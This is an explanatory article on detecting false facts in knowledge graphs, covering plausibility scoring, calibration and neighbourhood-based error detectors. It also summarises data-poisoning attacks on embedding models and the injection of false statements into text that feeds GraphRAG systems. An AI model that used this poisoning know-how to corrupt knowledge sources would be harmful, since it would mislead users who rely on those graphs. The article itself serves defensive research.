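# Detecting false facts injected into knowledge graphs: plausibility scores, ranking filters and attackers who optimise for realism

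## Knowledge graphs, how false facts enter them, and what a filter has to do

A knowledge graph is a database that records facts as links between entities such as people, places, drugs or diseases. Each link has a named type, called a relation, and a link together with the two entities at its ends makes up a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). A very small medical graph might hold five triples:

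- (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes)
- (type 2 diabetes, causes, nerve pain)
- (duloxetine, treats, nerve pain)
- (metformin, causes, vitamin B12 deficiency)
- (vitamin B12 deficiency, causes, nerve pain)

Much of a knowledge graph's value comes from chains of triples. No single triple connects metformin with nerve pain, but a program that follows the links can get from one to the other by two routes, through the disease the drug treats and through a deficiency it can cause. A doctor whose diabetic patient is in pain would want to know about both. Chains can also spread the damage from a false triple. Adding (duloxetine, treats, type 2 diabetes) to this graph changes the answer to every question whose chain includes that link.

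Real graphs are far larger. Google's, which supplies instant answers in search results, held 500 billion facts about 5 billion entities by May 2020. Wikidata, the open graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, held about 1.65 billion statements in early 2025. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) lists uses including question answering, recommender systems, drug discovery and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up material before it answers.

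### Link prediction and ranks

All these graphs have gaps. Link prediction is the task of filling them, for example by finding the missing entity in (metformin, treats, ?). The usual tool is an embedding model, which represents every entity and every relation as a vector (a list of numbers). The model computes a plausibility score from the vectors of a triple's three parts. In TransE, an early embedding model, the score is high when the head's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the tail's vector. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo explain in *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that training adjusts the vectors until triples in the graph score higher than triples that are not in it. The calculation need not use anything outside the graph. The score therefore measures how well a triple fits what the model has learned from the graph, so a false triple can also score high.

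To answer a query, the program fills the empty place with each entity in turn, scores each resulting triple, and sorts the triples by score. A triple's rank is its position in this list, and 1 is best. Researchers test a model by holding back some facts during training and checking the ranks of the correct answers.

Suppose researchers hold back five facts, and the right answers rank 1, 1, 2, 4 and 20. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by each rank, which here is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.56. Hits@k is the share of right answers among the top k. Here Hits@1 is 0.4, Hits@3 is 0.6 and Hits@10 is 0.8.

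The two measures can rank models differently. In an example from Moon and colleagues, one model places three correct answers at ranks 1, 2 and 50, and another places them at 2, 2 and 5. The first has the higher MRR, 0.51 against 0.40, but the second has the higher Hits@5 because all three of its answers are in the top five.

Neither measure depends much on the bottom of the list. When a true fact slips from rank 100 to rank 1,000, its contribution to the MRR falls by 0.009, and Hits@10 does not change. But a ranking filter is a defence that sorts facts by plausibility score and removes those below a cut-off, so it matters which true facts are near the bottom. Moon and colleagues compared two well-known models and found that both did much better on facts about popular entities and relations than on facts about obscure ones. A true statement about a rare disease may therefore score lower than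 a false one about a common disease.

### Two ways in for a false fact

The simplest way to put a false fact into an open graph is to edit it directly. In 2017 a vandal changed Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how far an edit can spread, since digital assistants, search engines and AI models all use data from Wikidata. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for its volunteer patrollers to examine one by one.

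False facts can also enter through text. Extraction programs, often large language models, now build many graphs by reading documents and writing out the facts they find as triples. In *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one over 328,839 hospital discharge summaries and had it list every cause and effect. It produced 1.31 million triples, about four per summary. Of the distinct links among them, 96.4% occurred exactly once, so a defender can't treat a fact as suspicious just because it has a single source. Lan and colleagues kept only links that appeared in at least two summaries, which left 42,798 out of 1.17 million. Besides discarding most of the links, a rule like that would stop a false statement only if the attacker had failed to place it in a second document.

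An attacker who uses the text route does not need access to the graph. The extraction program only has to read the false statement in a source such as a web page or a medical paper. This route matters most for GraphRAG systems, in which a language model answers questions from a graph that software has built from text.

### Accidents and injected facts

Most false triples that enter through text are accidents. According to *KGCQual* (Misra et al., 2026), the main source of error in automatically extracted graphs is the extraction stage, before the graph is assembled. How common the errors are depends heavily on the material and on what one counts.

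In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three language models to extract triples from the 2024 edition of a Chinese diabetes guideline. Experts labelled a sample of 1,888 triples as correct or incorrect. The researchers estimated that only 47.6% of triples were correct even in the class that conformed best to the graph's schema (its rules about which kinds of entity a relation may connect). *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a far lower error rate for graphs that a language model built while researching open-ended questions, with 2.4% of 6,014 triples found to be anomalous.

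Part of the gap arises because the standards differ. The experts in the diabetes study judged factual correctness, whereas the 2.4% covers triples that the source passage does not directly state, or that distort it. An extraction program that faithfully copies a false sentence makes no error by the second standard. Checking triples against their source text therefore helps against accidental errors, but gives no protection when someone has tampered with the source text.

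An injected fact is a false triple that someone inserts on purpose to change what the graph's users conclude. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar distinction between random, accidental noise and changes an attacker crafts to exploit a model's weaknesses. The distinction matters for a filter because absurd triples tend to score badly. An extraction program that confuses two entities may well produce an absurd triple, but a person who wants to promote a drug can look through many false triples and pick one that does not look absurd. A few injected facts in a graph like the diabetes one would also sit among thousands of accidental errors, so a detector could score well on the whole collection while missing every injected fact.

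### Poisoning an embedding model

Injected facts can also do harm indirectly, by changing what a model learns. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) first studied it on embedding models in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*. They chose a target fact, added or deleted a few other facts, and retrained the model, which shifted the target's score. Their method can raise or lower a score, but the experiments only tested lowering it. On WN18, a graph of relations between English words, adding six facts per target cut the MRR of 100 true facts under TransE from 0.39 to 0.21. Deleting one well-chosen fact per target instead cut it to 0.11. On FB15K, a denser graph, eight additions per target only cut the MRR from 0.26 to 0.24, and random additions lowered it at least as much.

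Adding facts to a graph has remained a less effective way to suppress true facts than deleting them. In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) let a language model choose a single change per target, and attacked only facts that four embedding models all ranked first, so the MRR started at 1. On a revised version of the word graph, one deletion per target lowered the DistMult model's MRR to 0.21, while one addition lowered it only to 0.92. This is mildly good news for defenders, since a person who plants text can add facts to a graph but has no direct means of deleting them. However, an attacker who wants people to believe a false fact, rather than to suppress a true one, can simply insert it.

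Zhang and colleagues also anticipated that a defender might inspect the facts around a target, so they tried changes one step further away in the graph. On WN18, twenty such additions per target lowered the MRR from 0.39 to 0.32. This attack was much weaker than one that changed the facts around the target, but a check limited to the target's own entities would not have detected it.

### Why absence proves nothing

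A defender cannot test a new fact just by looking it up in the graph, because every large graph is incomplete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small graph that records Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics but omits the one in Chemistry. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the graph is false, so Curie never won the Chemistry prize. The open-world assumption treats missing statements as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of its own employees, but most graphs built from the web need the open-world one, because their sources have gaps and extraction programs miss some of what the sources contain. *OMNIA* (2026) notes that missing triples are particularly common in graphs that language models build from text. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language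 Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that an empty query result does not establish that a statement is false.

Incompleteness also distorts ranks. Moon and colleagues describe a model that had to name places in Quebec, where the held-back answer was the town of Rosemère. The model ranked Rosemère 146th, but the graph already listed 137 of the places above it as being in Quebec. Researchers normally leave such known answers out of the count, which moves Rosemère up to 9th. Seven of the eight places still above it were also in Quebec, but the graph lacked those triples. Removing these seven moves Rosemère up to 2nd. A filter that relied on the raw rank of 146 would have treated a true fact as implausible.

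Looking a fact up in a second collection is of limited help. Lan and colleagues compared their hospital graph with SemMedDB, a database of statements that software has extracted from the medical literature. SemMedDB contained 886 of 2,047 cause-and-effect links whose two conditions occurred together in patients more often than chance would predict. A filter that required a match in SemMedDB would have rejected the other 57%.

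An injected fact and a previously unrecorded true fact are both new to the graph, so the filter has to tell them apart some other way. The most common candidate is the plausibility score.

### Measuring a detector

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of false facts that a detector flags at a given cut-off. The false alarm rate is the share of true facts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged facts that are false, and it depends on how rare false facts are.

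In a graph of 100,000 facts, 100 of them false, a filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would catch 90 false facts but also remove 4,995 true ones, so its precision would be below 2%. Readers can learn very little from a detection rate about what a filter would do to a real graph unless they also know the false alarm rate and how many false facts the test contained.

Moving the cut-off to detect more false facts also raises the false alarm rate. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen false fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The quality score that Hu and colleagues computed for their diabetes triples reached an AUC of 0.748 on the newer guideline, so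 it put a correct and an incorrect triple in the wrong order about one time in four.

Trokhymovych and colleagues did much better on Wikidata vandalism, with an AUC of 0.924. Their detector also uses information about the editor, such as the age of the account, which a plausibility score lacks. Even so, patrollers would have to review 29% of all edits in the test set to catch 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% using the system in place at the time. An automatic filter with the same cut-off would delete the harmless edits in that 29%, which a patroller could leave in place.

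## How a model scores the plausibility of a single fact

DistMult is one of the simplest embedding models, and its plausibility score takes only multiplication and addition. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, showed that on a graph drawn from the general-knowledge database Freebase it predicted missing links better than several more elaborate models. The score multiplies the numbers at the same position in the three vectors and adds up the results:

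score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ

Yang and colleagues gave each entity 100 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take a head with the vector (1, 2) and a relation with the vector (0.5, 1). Multiplying them position by position gives (0.5, 2). Three possible tails then score as follows:

- (2, 1) scores 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3
- (−1, 1) scores 0.5 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1.5
- (2, −1) scores 0.5 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = −1

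A tail scores well when its numbers have the same signs as those in the product (0.5, 2), especially where the product's numbers are large. The second position counts four times as much as the first here, so (2, −1) scores lowest even though its first number adds as much to the score as that of the top-scoring tail.

### How training produces the scores

The vectors start out random. Training them takes false triples as well as true ones, but a graph contains none marked as false, so the program makes its own by swapping the head or the tail of a true triple for another entity. This is negative sampling. From (duloxetine, treats, nerve pain) it might produce (duloxetine, treats, metformin) or (vitamin B12 deficiency, treats, nerve pain). Yang and colleagues made two corrupted triples for every true one, one with a new head and one with a new tail, and computed a penalty for each:

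penalty = max(false score − true score + 1, 0)

The penalty is zero once the true triple scores at least 1 higher than the false one. Suppose that early in training the true tail has the vector (−1, 1) and scores 1.5, while the swapped-in tail has the vector (2, 1) and scores 3. The penalty is then 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. To reduce it, the program adds a small multiple of the template (0.5, 2) to the true tail and subtracts the same amount from the false one. With a multiple of 0.1, the true tail moves to (−0.95, 1.2) and scores 1.925, and the false tail moves to (1.95, 0.8) and scores 2.575. The penalty falls to 1.65. The program adjusts the head and the relation in the same way, and repeats this over the whole graph. Yang and colleagues made 100 passes over the Freebase graph.

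The model uses the same vector for an entity in every triple the entity appears in, so drugs with similar links end up with similar vectors. This similarity lets the model score new facts. If most of these drugs treat a certain disease, the model gives a high score to the triple in which another such drug treats it, whether or not the graph contains that triple.

Negative sampling has two weaknesses that matter for a filter. Some corrupted triples are true facts missing from the graph, and training pushes their scores down. Most of the others are absurd, because a random entity rarely makes sense in place of a disease or a drug. The model therefore trains on many more absurd triples than plausible false ones.

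DistMult gives a triple the same score when its head and tail are exchanged, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (2017) points out that DistMult can therefore represent only symmetric relations, such as "is married to", and *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls the assumption that all relations are symmetric "clearly unrealistic". For a defender, this means that the false triple (nerve pain, causes, type 2 diabetes) scores exactly as high as the true triple it reverses. Benchmark results hardly reveal the problem. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, DistMult put the right answer in the top ten for 57.7% of queries on the Freebase graph, against 53.9% for TransE, which does distinguish the two directions.

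TransE uses addition instead of DistMult's multiplication. It scores a fact as the negative distance between h + r and t, so the highest possible score is zero. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) introduced ComplEx, which keeps the multiplication but uses complex numbers so that the score can change when the head and tail are swapped.

### Why a raw score is not a probability

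The penalty depends only on the gap in score between a true triple and its corrupted versions, which always share its relation, so nothing in it puts the scores of different relations on a common scale. Suppose true "treats" triples score around 3 and false ones around 1, while true "causes" triples score around 8 and false ones around 6. Every gap is 2, so every penalty is zero. But a single cut-off at 4 would reject all the "treats" triples and accept all the "causes" triples, including the false ones.

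The traditional remedy is to set a separate threshold for each relation, choosing the cut-off that classifies the most triples correctly in a set labelled true or false. Tabacof and Costabello (2019), in *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, did this for YAGO39K, a graph of facts about people, places, events and sports teams. Their thresholds ran from −1.33 for the strictest relation to −4.22 for the most lenient, so a triple scoring −3 would pass under one relation and fail under another.

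Each relation's threshold needs its own labelled examples, and many relations are rare. The Freebase graph that Yang and colleagues used has 1,345 relations, but only 401 have 100 or more training triples. Thresholds for the rest would depend on few labelled examples.

Another common step is to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Scores of 3, 1.5 and −1 become 0.95, 0.82 and 0.27. These numbers may not be accurate probabilities, since nothing guarantees that 95% of the triples with a score of 3 are true. TransE's scores, for example, never exceed zero, so the logistic function never returns more than 0.5, and a rule that accepts only triples above 0.5 rejects every triple.

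### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often triples are true, so about 70 of every 100 triples to which it gives 0.7 should be true. Tabacof and Costabello tested four embedding models on three graphs, using test sets in which half the triples were false. With uncalibrated scores and a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 61.1%, compared with 50% for calling every triple false. They also computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Predicting 0.5 for every triple would give a Brier score of 0.25, and all twelve combinations of model and graph did worse with uncalibrated scores.

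Platt scaling corrects the score by replacing it with 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × score + b))) and chooses a and b to fit a set of labelled triples. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Both corrections helped a great deal in tests. Isotonic regression raised the accuracy of TransE on WN11, a graph of word relations, from 50.7% to 88.9%, and that of DistMult on YAGO39K from 56.7% to 89.3%.

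However, neither correction can improve the order of the facts. Tabacof and Costabello fitted a single curve to the whole graph. The curve never falls as the raw score rises, so a fact with a higher raw score keeps a probability at least as high. A ranking filter would therefore gain nothing from this kind of calibration. The single curve also leaves relations on their different scales, which probably explains why relation-specific thresholds did better in some cases. On FB13, a graph about famous people, ComplEx reached 83.6% with relation-specific thresholds and at most 74.2% with calibration and one cut-off.

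Calibration needs examples of false triples, which most graphs lack. Tabacof and Costabello showed that corrupted triples can stand in for them, with slightly lower accuracy, if the user specifies the base rate, which is the share of facts that are true. Suppose the program makes 20 corrupted triples for each true one and the user expects 95% of facts to be true. The method then gives each true triple a weight of 20 and each corrupted one a weight of 1/0.95 − 1, or about 0.053. The 20 corrupted triples together weigh about 1.05, so the true triple has 95% of the total weight. Calibration requires a base rate, and a defender seldom knows how many of the incoming facts are false.

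The tests with corrupted triples also treated any triple missing from the graph as false. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) criticises the earlier work for relying on this closed-world assumption. Calibrated probabilities hold for facts like those used to fit them. If the false facts used in the fitting were random swaps, a probability of 0.9 is no longer accurate once an attacker injects false facts chosen because they score well.

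### One classifier for each relation

Cavalleri, Alavinezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility-Driven Prioritization of Candidate Biomedical Annotations*, went further than separate thresholds and trained a separate classifier for each relation. They wanted to help curators, the experts who check new entries for biomedical graphs, decide which ones to look at first. They trained 98 classifiers across five graphs, each with between 1.6 million and 21.8 million links.

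They used TransE to give each entity a vector of 32 numbers, and multiplied the head and tail vectors position by position to represent the pair. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell pairs linked by one relation from unlinked pairs. To create the unlinked pairs, they divided the entities into communities with many links inside them and paired entities from different communities. Compared with random pairs, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for true and false triples) by 5.8% on average.

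The gain is hard to interpret because Cavalleri and colleagues generated the false triples for testing in the same way as those for training, and pairs from different communities may be easier to recognise as unrelated. Their comparison on identical true triples is more convincing. The classifier trained with communities gave these triples a higher median score in 92 of the 98 cases. However, this comparison does not test whether the classifier would also give higher scores to false triples within a community.

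A classifier's confidence in one relation doesn't account for other relations that could join the same two entities. For example, a gene may be associated with a disease, or the disease may raise or lower the gene's activity. Cavalleri and colleagues therefore tried three further scores. Gain weights the confidence in the proposed relation and in its strongest competitor by the reliability of their classifiers, subtracts the second from the first, and applies the logistic function to the difference. Combo averages Gain with the plain confidence in the proposed relation. SoftMax compares the proposed relation with its two strongest competitors at once.

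Ten percent of the true triples were held back, and the scores were compared on three main measures. Acceptance is the average score of the held-back true triples. Rejection is 1 minus the average score of the generated false triples. Competitor separation is the share of true triples for which the scores of the proposed relation and its strongest competitor fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

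| Score | Acceptance | Rejection | Competitor separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 80.4% | 86.5% | 51.2% |
| Gain | 73.2% | 52.8% | 99.3% |
| Combo | 76.9% | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| SoftMax | 63.0% | 82.8% | 94.3% |

Plain confidence was the best at telling true triples from false ones. Gain did poorly on false triples because, when no relation fits a pair, all the confidences are low, so their difference is near zero and the logistic function returns about 0.5. Gain's 99.3% for separation is also less impressive than it looks. A score based on the difference between two relations will nearly always put them on opposite sides of the threshold, and the measure counts the triple as a success even if the wrong relation is above it.

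Cavalleri and colleagues call the average of acceptance and rejection the calibration rate, and plain confidence reached 83.4% on this measure. They use "calibration" differently from Tabacof and Costabello. A classifier that gave 0.6 to every true triple and 0.4 to every false one would separate them perfectly but have a calibration rate of only 60%.

The most realistic test used 469 candidate facts that a language model had extracted from 50 scientific articles. A biomedical expert judged each one, and the researchers compared the verdicts with the Combo score. The score placed 220 candidates in a middle zone meant for human review. For the remaining 249, its classification matched the expert's in 207 cases, or 83%. Sixteen of the 42 mismatches involved the relations "regulates", "positively regulates" and "negatively regulates", which the researchers say are hard to distinguish using only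 the graph's structure. A defender would want to catch a change from "positively" to "negatively" because it reverses the meaning of a fact.

### Entity types and descriptions

Many graphs also store each entity's type and a short description of it. *Embedding Learning with Triple Trustiness on Noisy Knowledge Graph* (Zhao, Feng and Gallinari, 2019) presents TransT, a model that uses both to estimate how trustworthy a triple is.

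For the type check, TransT replaces the two entities with their types and tests, as TransE does, whether the result fits the relation. A book cannot be born in a state, so the check lowers the score of (*Pride and Prejudice*, was born in, Hawaii). It does not lower the score of (Donald Trump, was born in, Hawaii), which is also false, because a person can be born in a state. The description check is meant to catch such cases. It picks out keywords from the descriptions of the two entities, turns them into vectors with a neural network, and applies the same TransE test.

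TransT gives each triple two trust values, one for each check, and both start at 1. Whenever a triple fails a check during training, its value for that check falls by 5%, and whenever it passes, the value rises by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. After 14 failures in a row, the value is just below 0.5. TransT weights each triple by the average of its two values, so less trusted triples have less influence on the vectors. This is meant to limit a problem with ordinary embedding models, which fit their vectors to false triples as closely as to true ones.

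The researchers tested TransT on three versions of the FB15K graph in which others had planted errors equal to about 10%, 20% and 40% of the original training triples. Each planted error replaced the head or tail of a true triple with an entity that already occurred in the same position with the same relation. A false birthplace was still a place, for example, so the type check provided little evidence of error. Adding the descriptions improved detection markedly. At a cut-off that caught about 40% of the planted errors, between 60% and 78% of the flagged triples were false.

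TransT did better on the noisier graphs, partly because they contain more errors to find. Flagging triples at random would give a precision of 9% on the cleanest version and 28% on the noisiest. On a separate test of telling true triples from false ones, TransT was 80.1% to 82.4% accurate, compared with 76.9% to 81.3% for plain TransE. Using types and descriptions improved the score somewhat, but about one triple in five was still misclassified.

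### Resource flow and connecting paths

In *Triple Trustworthiness Measurement for Knowledge Graph*, Jia, Xiang and Chen (2019) reported much higher accuracy with a model that combines three kinds of evidence. It estimates whether the two entities are related at all, whether the stated relation suits them, and whether other facts in the graph support the triple.

The model tests whether two entities are related at all by simulating the flow of a resource through the graph. One unit starts at the head entity and spreads along the links, with more flowing through links that represent several relations. At each step, 15% of the resource jumps to random entities, which keeps it from getting stuck in loops. Once the flow settles, the amount at the tail entity indicates how strongly the two entities are connected. A small neural network combines this amount with the number of links at each entity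 and the distance between them.

The relation estimate comes from TransE. The model compares the distance between h + r and t with a threshold for that relation. A triple at the threshold gets a probability of 0.5, and smaller distances get higher probabilities. Because each relation has its own threshold, scores are comparable across relations.

The model looks for supporting facts by searching for paths from head to tail. In Jia and colleagues' example, Osama bin Laden was born in Riyadh, and Riyadh is a city in Saudi Arabia, which together support the triple (Bin Laden, nationality, Saudi Arabia). The model keeps the three paths whose entities and relations are closest in meaning to the triple. It then processes each path link by link with a recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences. A final network combines the three estimates into a trust value between 0 and 1, and the model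 classifies a triple as false if the value is below 0.5.

FB15K has no labelled errors, so Jia and colleagues created one fake triple for each of its 592,213 true ones by replacing the head, the relation or the tail. Each replacement had to appear in the same position elsewhere in the dataset. For example, (Newton, nationality, England) could become (Newton, nationality, American), whereas (Newton, nationality, Google) would be too easy to detect. The test set contained 59,071 true triples and the same number of fakes.

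The full model classified 97.7% of them correctly, or 98.1% when it used TransH, a refinement of TransE, for its vectors. Used alone, resource flow classified 81.1% correctly, TransE 86.8% and paths 88.1%. The large improvement from combining them suggests that the three kinds of evidence lead to different errors.

The test has a flaw, though, because Jia and colleagues built the graph for resource flow and path search from all 592,213 true triples, including those in the test set. The head and tail of every true test triple therefore had a direct link in that graph, while those of a fake with a swapped entity usually had none. The researchers do not report removing these links, so the model may have partly learned to detect whether a triple was already in the graph. A defender cannot rely on this clue, because a new fact has no direct link before it is added to the graph and has one afterwards,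 whether or not it is true.

Using equal numbers of true and fake triples also makes the result look better than it is. In a graph with 100 false facts among 100,000, an error rate of 2.3% on both true and false triples would give a precision of only 4%.

### Typical facts and true facts

All these scores measure how typical a triple is, given the graph and any descriptions that come with it. They work as well as they do because typical triples are more often true than atypical ones. But a false triple can also be typical, and a true one atypical.

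Suppose a DistMult model is trained on a graph built from the medical literature of 1980, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. It learns the vector (2, −1) for ulcers, where the first number is high for digestive complaints and the second is high for infections. (Real vectors seldom have such tidy meanings.) It also learns (1, 1) for "causes", (1.5, 0) for spicy food, and (0.5, 2) for a bacterium that lives in the stomach. The triple (spicy food, causes, ulcers) then scores 3, and (stomach bacterium, causes, ulcers) scores −1. The model has scored the false triple above the true one, since the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers and spicy food does not. Training it for longer on the same graph would not help, because the 1980 literature treated ulcers as unlike infections.

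The results of Cavalleri and colleagues show signs of the same problem. Off-label use, in which doctors prescribe a drug for something other than its approved purpose, was among the relations their classifiers handled worst. In one graph, the classifier trained with random pairs recognised only 51% of the true off-label uses, about the same as random guessing. Training with communities raised this to 66%. The graph had only about 1,100 such facts, so lack of data may partly explain the low scores. But a classifier for genetic interactions in another graph learned from about 2,000 facts and recognised at least 96% of the true ones with either method.

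An entity's unfamiliarity in a role can be a misleading sign of error. Lee (2025), in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, tested whether a model's answers are more likely to be wrong when they put an entity in a role it has never had before, such as a drug that has never been the head of a "treats" triple. Lee counted an answer as wrong if it was not among the held-out recorded answers. With a weakly trained ComplEx model, which answered 10% of the queries on a Freebase graph correctly, unfamiliar roles predicted errors with an AUC of 0.689. With a better-trained version, which answered 44% correctly, the AUC fell to 0.364. An AUC below 0.5 means that answers with unfamiliar roles were right more often than the others.

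The reversal also occurred on a second graph but not on a third, and it disappeared when Lee weighted every relation equally instead of pooling all the answers. A rule that penalises unfamiliar facts may therefore work with one model but backfire with its successor, or work for only some relations.

*Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical falsehood that five embedding models, including TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, all classified as true. It is the triple (MKRN3 gene, has gene product, NPTX1 protein). The triple has the right types, since genes do produce proteins, and the two entities are close together in the graph, because the protein that MKRN3 produces interacts with NPTX1. But NPTX1 is the product of a different gene, on a different chromosome. The researchers' own system rejected the triple using the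 rule that if a gene produces one protein, and that protein interacts with another, the gene does not produce the second protein. The graph already contained both facts the rule needed.

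## Detectors that compare a fact with its surroundings, and their results on planted errors

The rule that exposed the false MKRN3 triple compared it with two other facts in the graph. Such rules differ between subject areas, and someone has to find them for each new graph. Several detectors instead learn from the graph how a true fact normally fits with the facts around it. Real graphs rarely have labelled errors, so researchers test these detectors on planted errors, which are false triples they add themselves.

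### Comparing a triple with its neighbours

*Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector called CAGED, which builds two views of the graph in which every triple is a node. In the first view, a triple's neighbours are the triples that contain its head entity, and in the second they are those that contain its tail. In the small medical graph, for example, (type 2 diabetes, causes, nerve pain) has one neighbour in the first view, (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes), and two in the second, (duloxetine, treats, nerve pain) and (vitamin B12 deficiency, causes, nerve pain).

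A neural network then computes a vector for the triple from its neighbours in each view. It gives more weight to relevant neighbours and ignores any whose weight is below a threshold, which limits the influence of other false triples nearby. Training makes the two vectors of the same triple similar to each other and different from those of other triples. This tends to work less well for a false triple, because the facts around its head have little to do with the facts around its tail. CAGED combines the agreement between the views with TransE's distance between h + r and t:

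confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(similarity − λ × distance)))

The similarity runs from −1 to 1, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. If λ is 1, a triple with similarity 0.8 and distance 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.57, and one with similarity 0.1 and distance 1.5 gets 0.20.

To test CAGED, the researchers planted errors equal to 5% of each graph, sorted all the triples by confidence, and flagged those at the bottom. When a detector flags exactly as many triples as there are errors, its precision equals its detection rate. On FB15K-237, a revised version of the Freebase graph, this figure was 59.5%. Of about 15,500 flagged triples, roughly 9,200 were false and 6,300 were true. Flagging only the most suspicious 1% raised the precision to 85.2%, but caught just 17.1% of the errors. (Even a perfect detector could catch only 20% this way.)

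Catching most of the errors requires flagging many more triples. On NELL-995, a graph that software extracted from the web, CAGED had to flag 15% of all triples to catch 75.3% of the planted errors, and three out of four of the triples it flagged were true.

The same tests included the model by Jia and colleagues that had classified 97.7% of triples correctly when half of them were fake. When 5% of triples were errors, it found only 39.6% to 57.9% of the errors, depending on the graph, though it still did better than plain TransE.

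Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Error Detection on Knowledge Graphs with Triple Embedding*, built their detector, TripleNet, on a single network of triples, in which two triples are neighbours if they share an entity. TripleNet's suspicion score adds two distances. The first is a version of TransE's distance, which measures how well the three parts of the triple fit together. The second is the distance between the triple's own vector and a vector computed from its neighbours. Half the planted errors gave a true triple the wrong relation, and the other half linked two unrelated entities. On a graph from NELL, the first distance alone found 40.6% of the errors, the second alone 42.2%, and the two together 43.5%, so looking at the neighbours added only about three percentage points to a check of the triple itself.

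A third detector, AEKE, also uses the kinds of attribute each entity has, but not their values (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *Integrating Entity Attributes for Error-Aware Knowledge Graph Embedding*). An entity with a birth date and a nationality is probably a person, and one with a latitude and a population is probably a place, so a triple linking them by marriage is suspicious even if the graph does not record their types. AEKE's confidence score combines this check with the triple's inner consistency and its fit with neighbouring triples.

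Adding attributes raised the share of errors found on FB15K-237 from 59.6% to 61.4%. The gain may be small because the researchers chose replacement entities as in the TransT test, so a false spouse was usually still a person, with a person's attributes.

The table gives the results of all three detectors with 5% planted errors. The last column shows how plain TransE did on the same test.

| Detector | Graph | Precision, top 1% flagged | Precision and detection rate, top 5% flagged | TransE, top 5% flagged |
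|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGED | FB15K-237 | 85.2% | 59.5% | 48.8% |
| CAGED | WN18RR | 82.6% | 46.9% | 33.1% |
| CAGED | NELL-995 | 85.0% | 51.6% | 38.3% |
| TripleNet | NELL | 73.8% | 43.5% | 36.6% |
| TripleNet | DBpedia | 84.4% | 49.7% | 38.3% |
| AEKE | FB15K-237 | 89.2% | 61.4% | 48.8% |
| AEKE | DB15K | 85.3% | 58.2% | 44.3% |
| AEKE | YAGO15K | 77.8% | 44.0% | 27.9% |

At the 5% cut-off, random flagging would find 5% of the errors, so all these detectors do better than chance. But between 39% and 57% of the triples they flagged were true. The AEKE paper warns against deleting everything a detector flags, because entities with few links would lose much of what the graph records about them. AEKE instead gives suspicious triples less weight in training. With planted errors at 15% of FB15K-237, AEKE's MRR for predicting missing links fell from 0.427 on the clean graph to 0.417, while TransE's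 fell from 0.302 to 0.267.

The NELL results may understate the detectors' precision. According to *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025), about 26% of NELL's triples are false, but the tests treat every original triple as true. If the NELL graph in the TripleNet test had the same error rate, it already contained about 60,000 errors, roughly five times as many as the researchers planted. Any of these that a detector flagged would have counted as a false alarm.

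### Looking for the fact with the least influence

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE, a method that estimates how much a fact's score would change if the model had trained without one of the fact's neighbours. A true neighbour often supports the fact, so leaving it out lowers the score, whereas leaving out a false neighbour hardly changes the score because it usually has little to do with the fact. The neighbour with the least influence is therefore the most likely to be false.

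Retraining the model for each neighbour would take far too long on a large graph. CRIAGE covers only neighbours with the same tail, and treats the tail's vector as the only one that moves when a neighbour is left out. It estimates the size of that shift from the slope and curvature of the training penalty. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the estimates on two graphs small enough to retrain on. The estimated order of the neighbours closely matched the order found by retraining, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.99.

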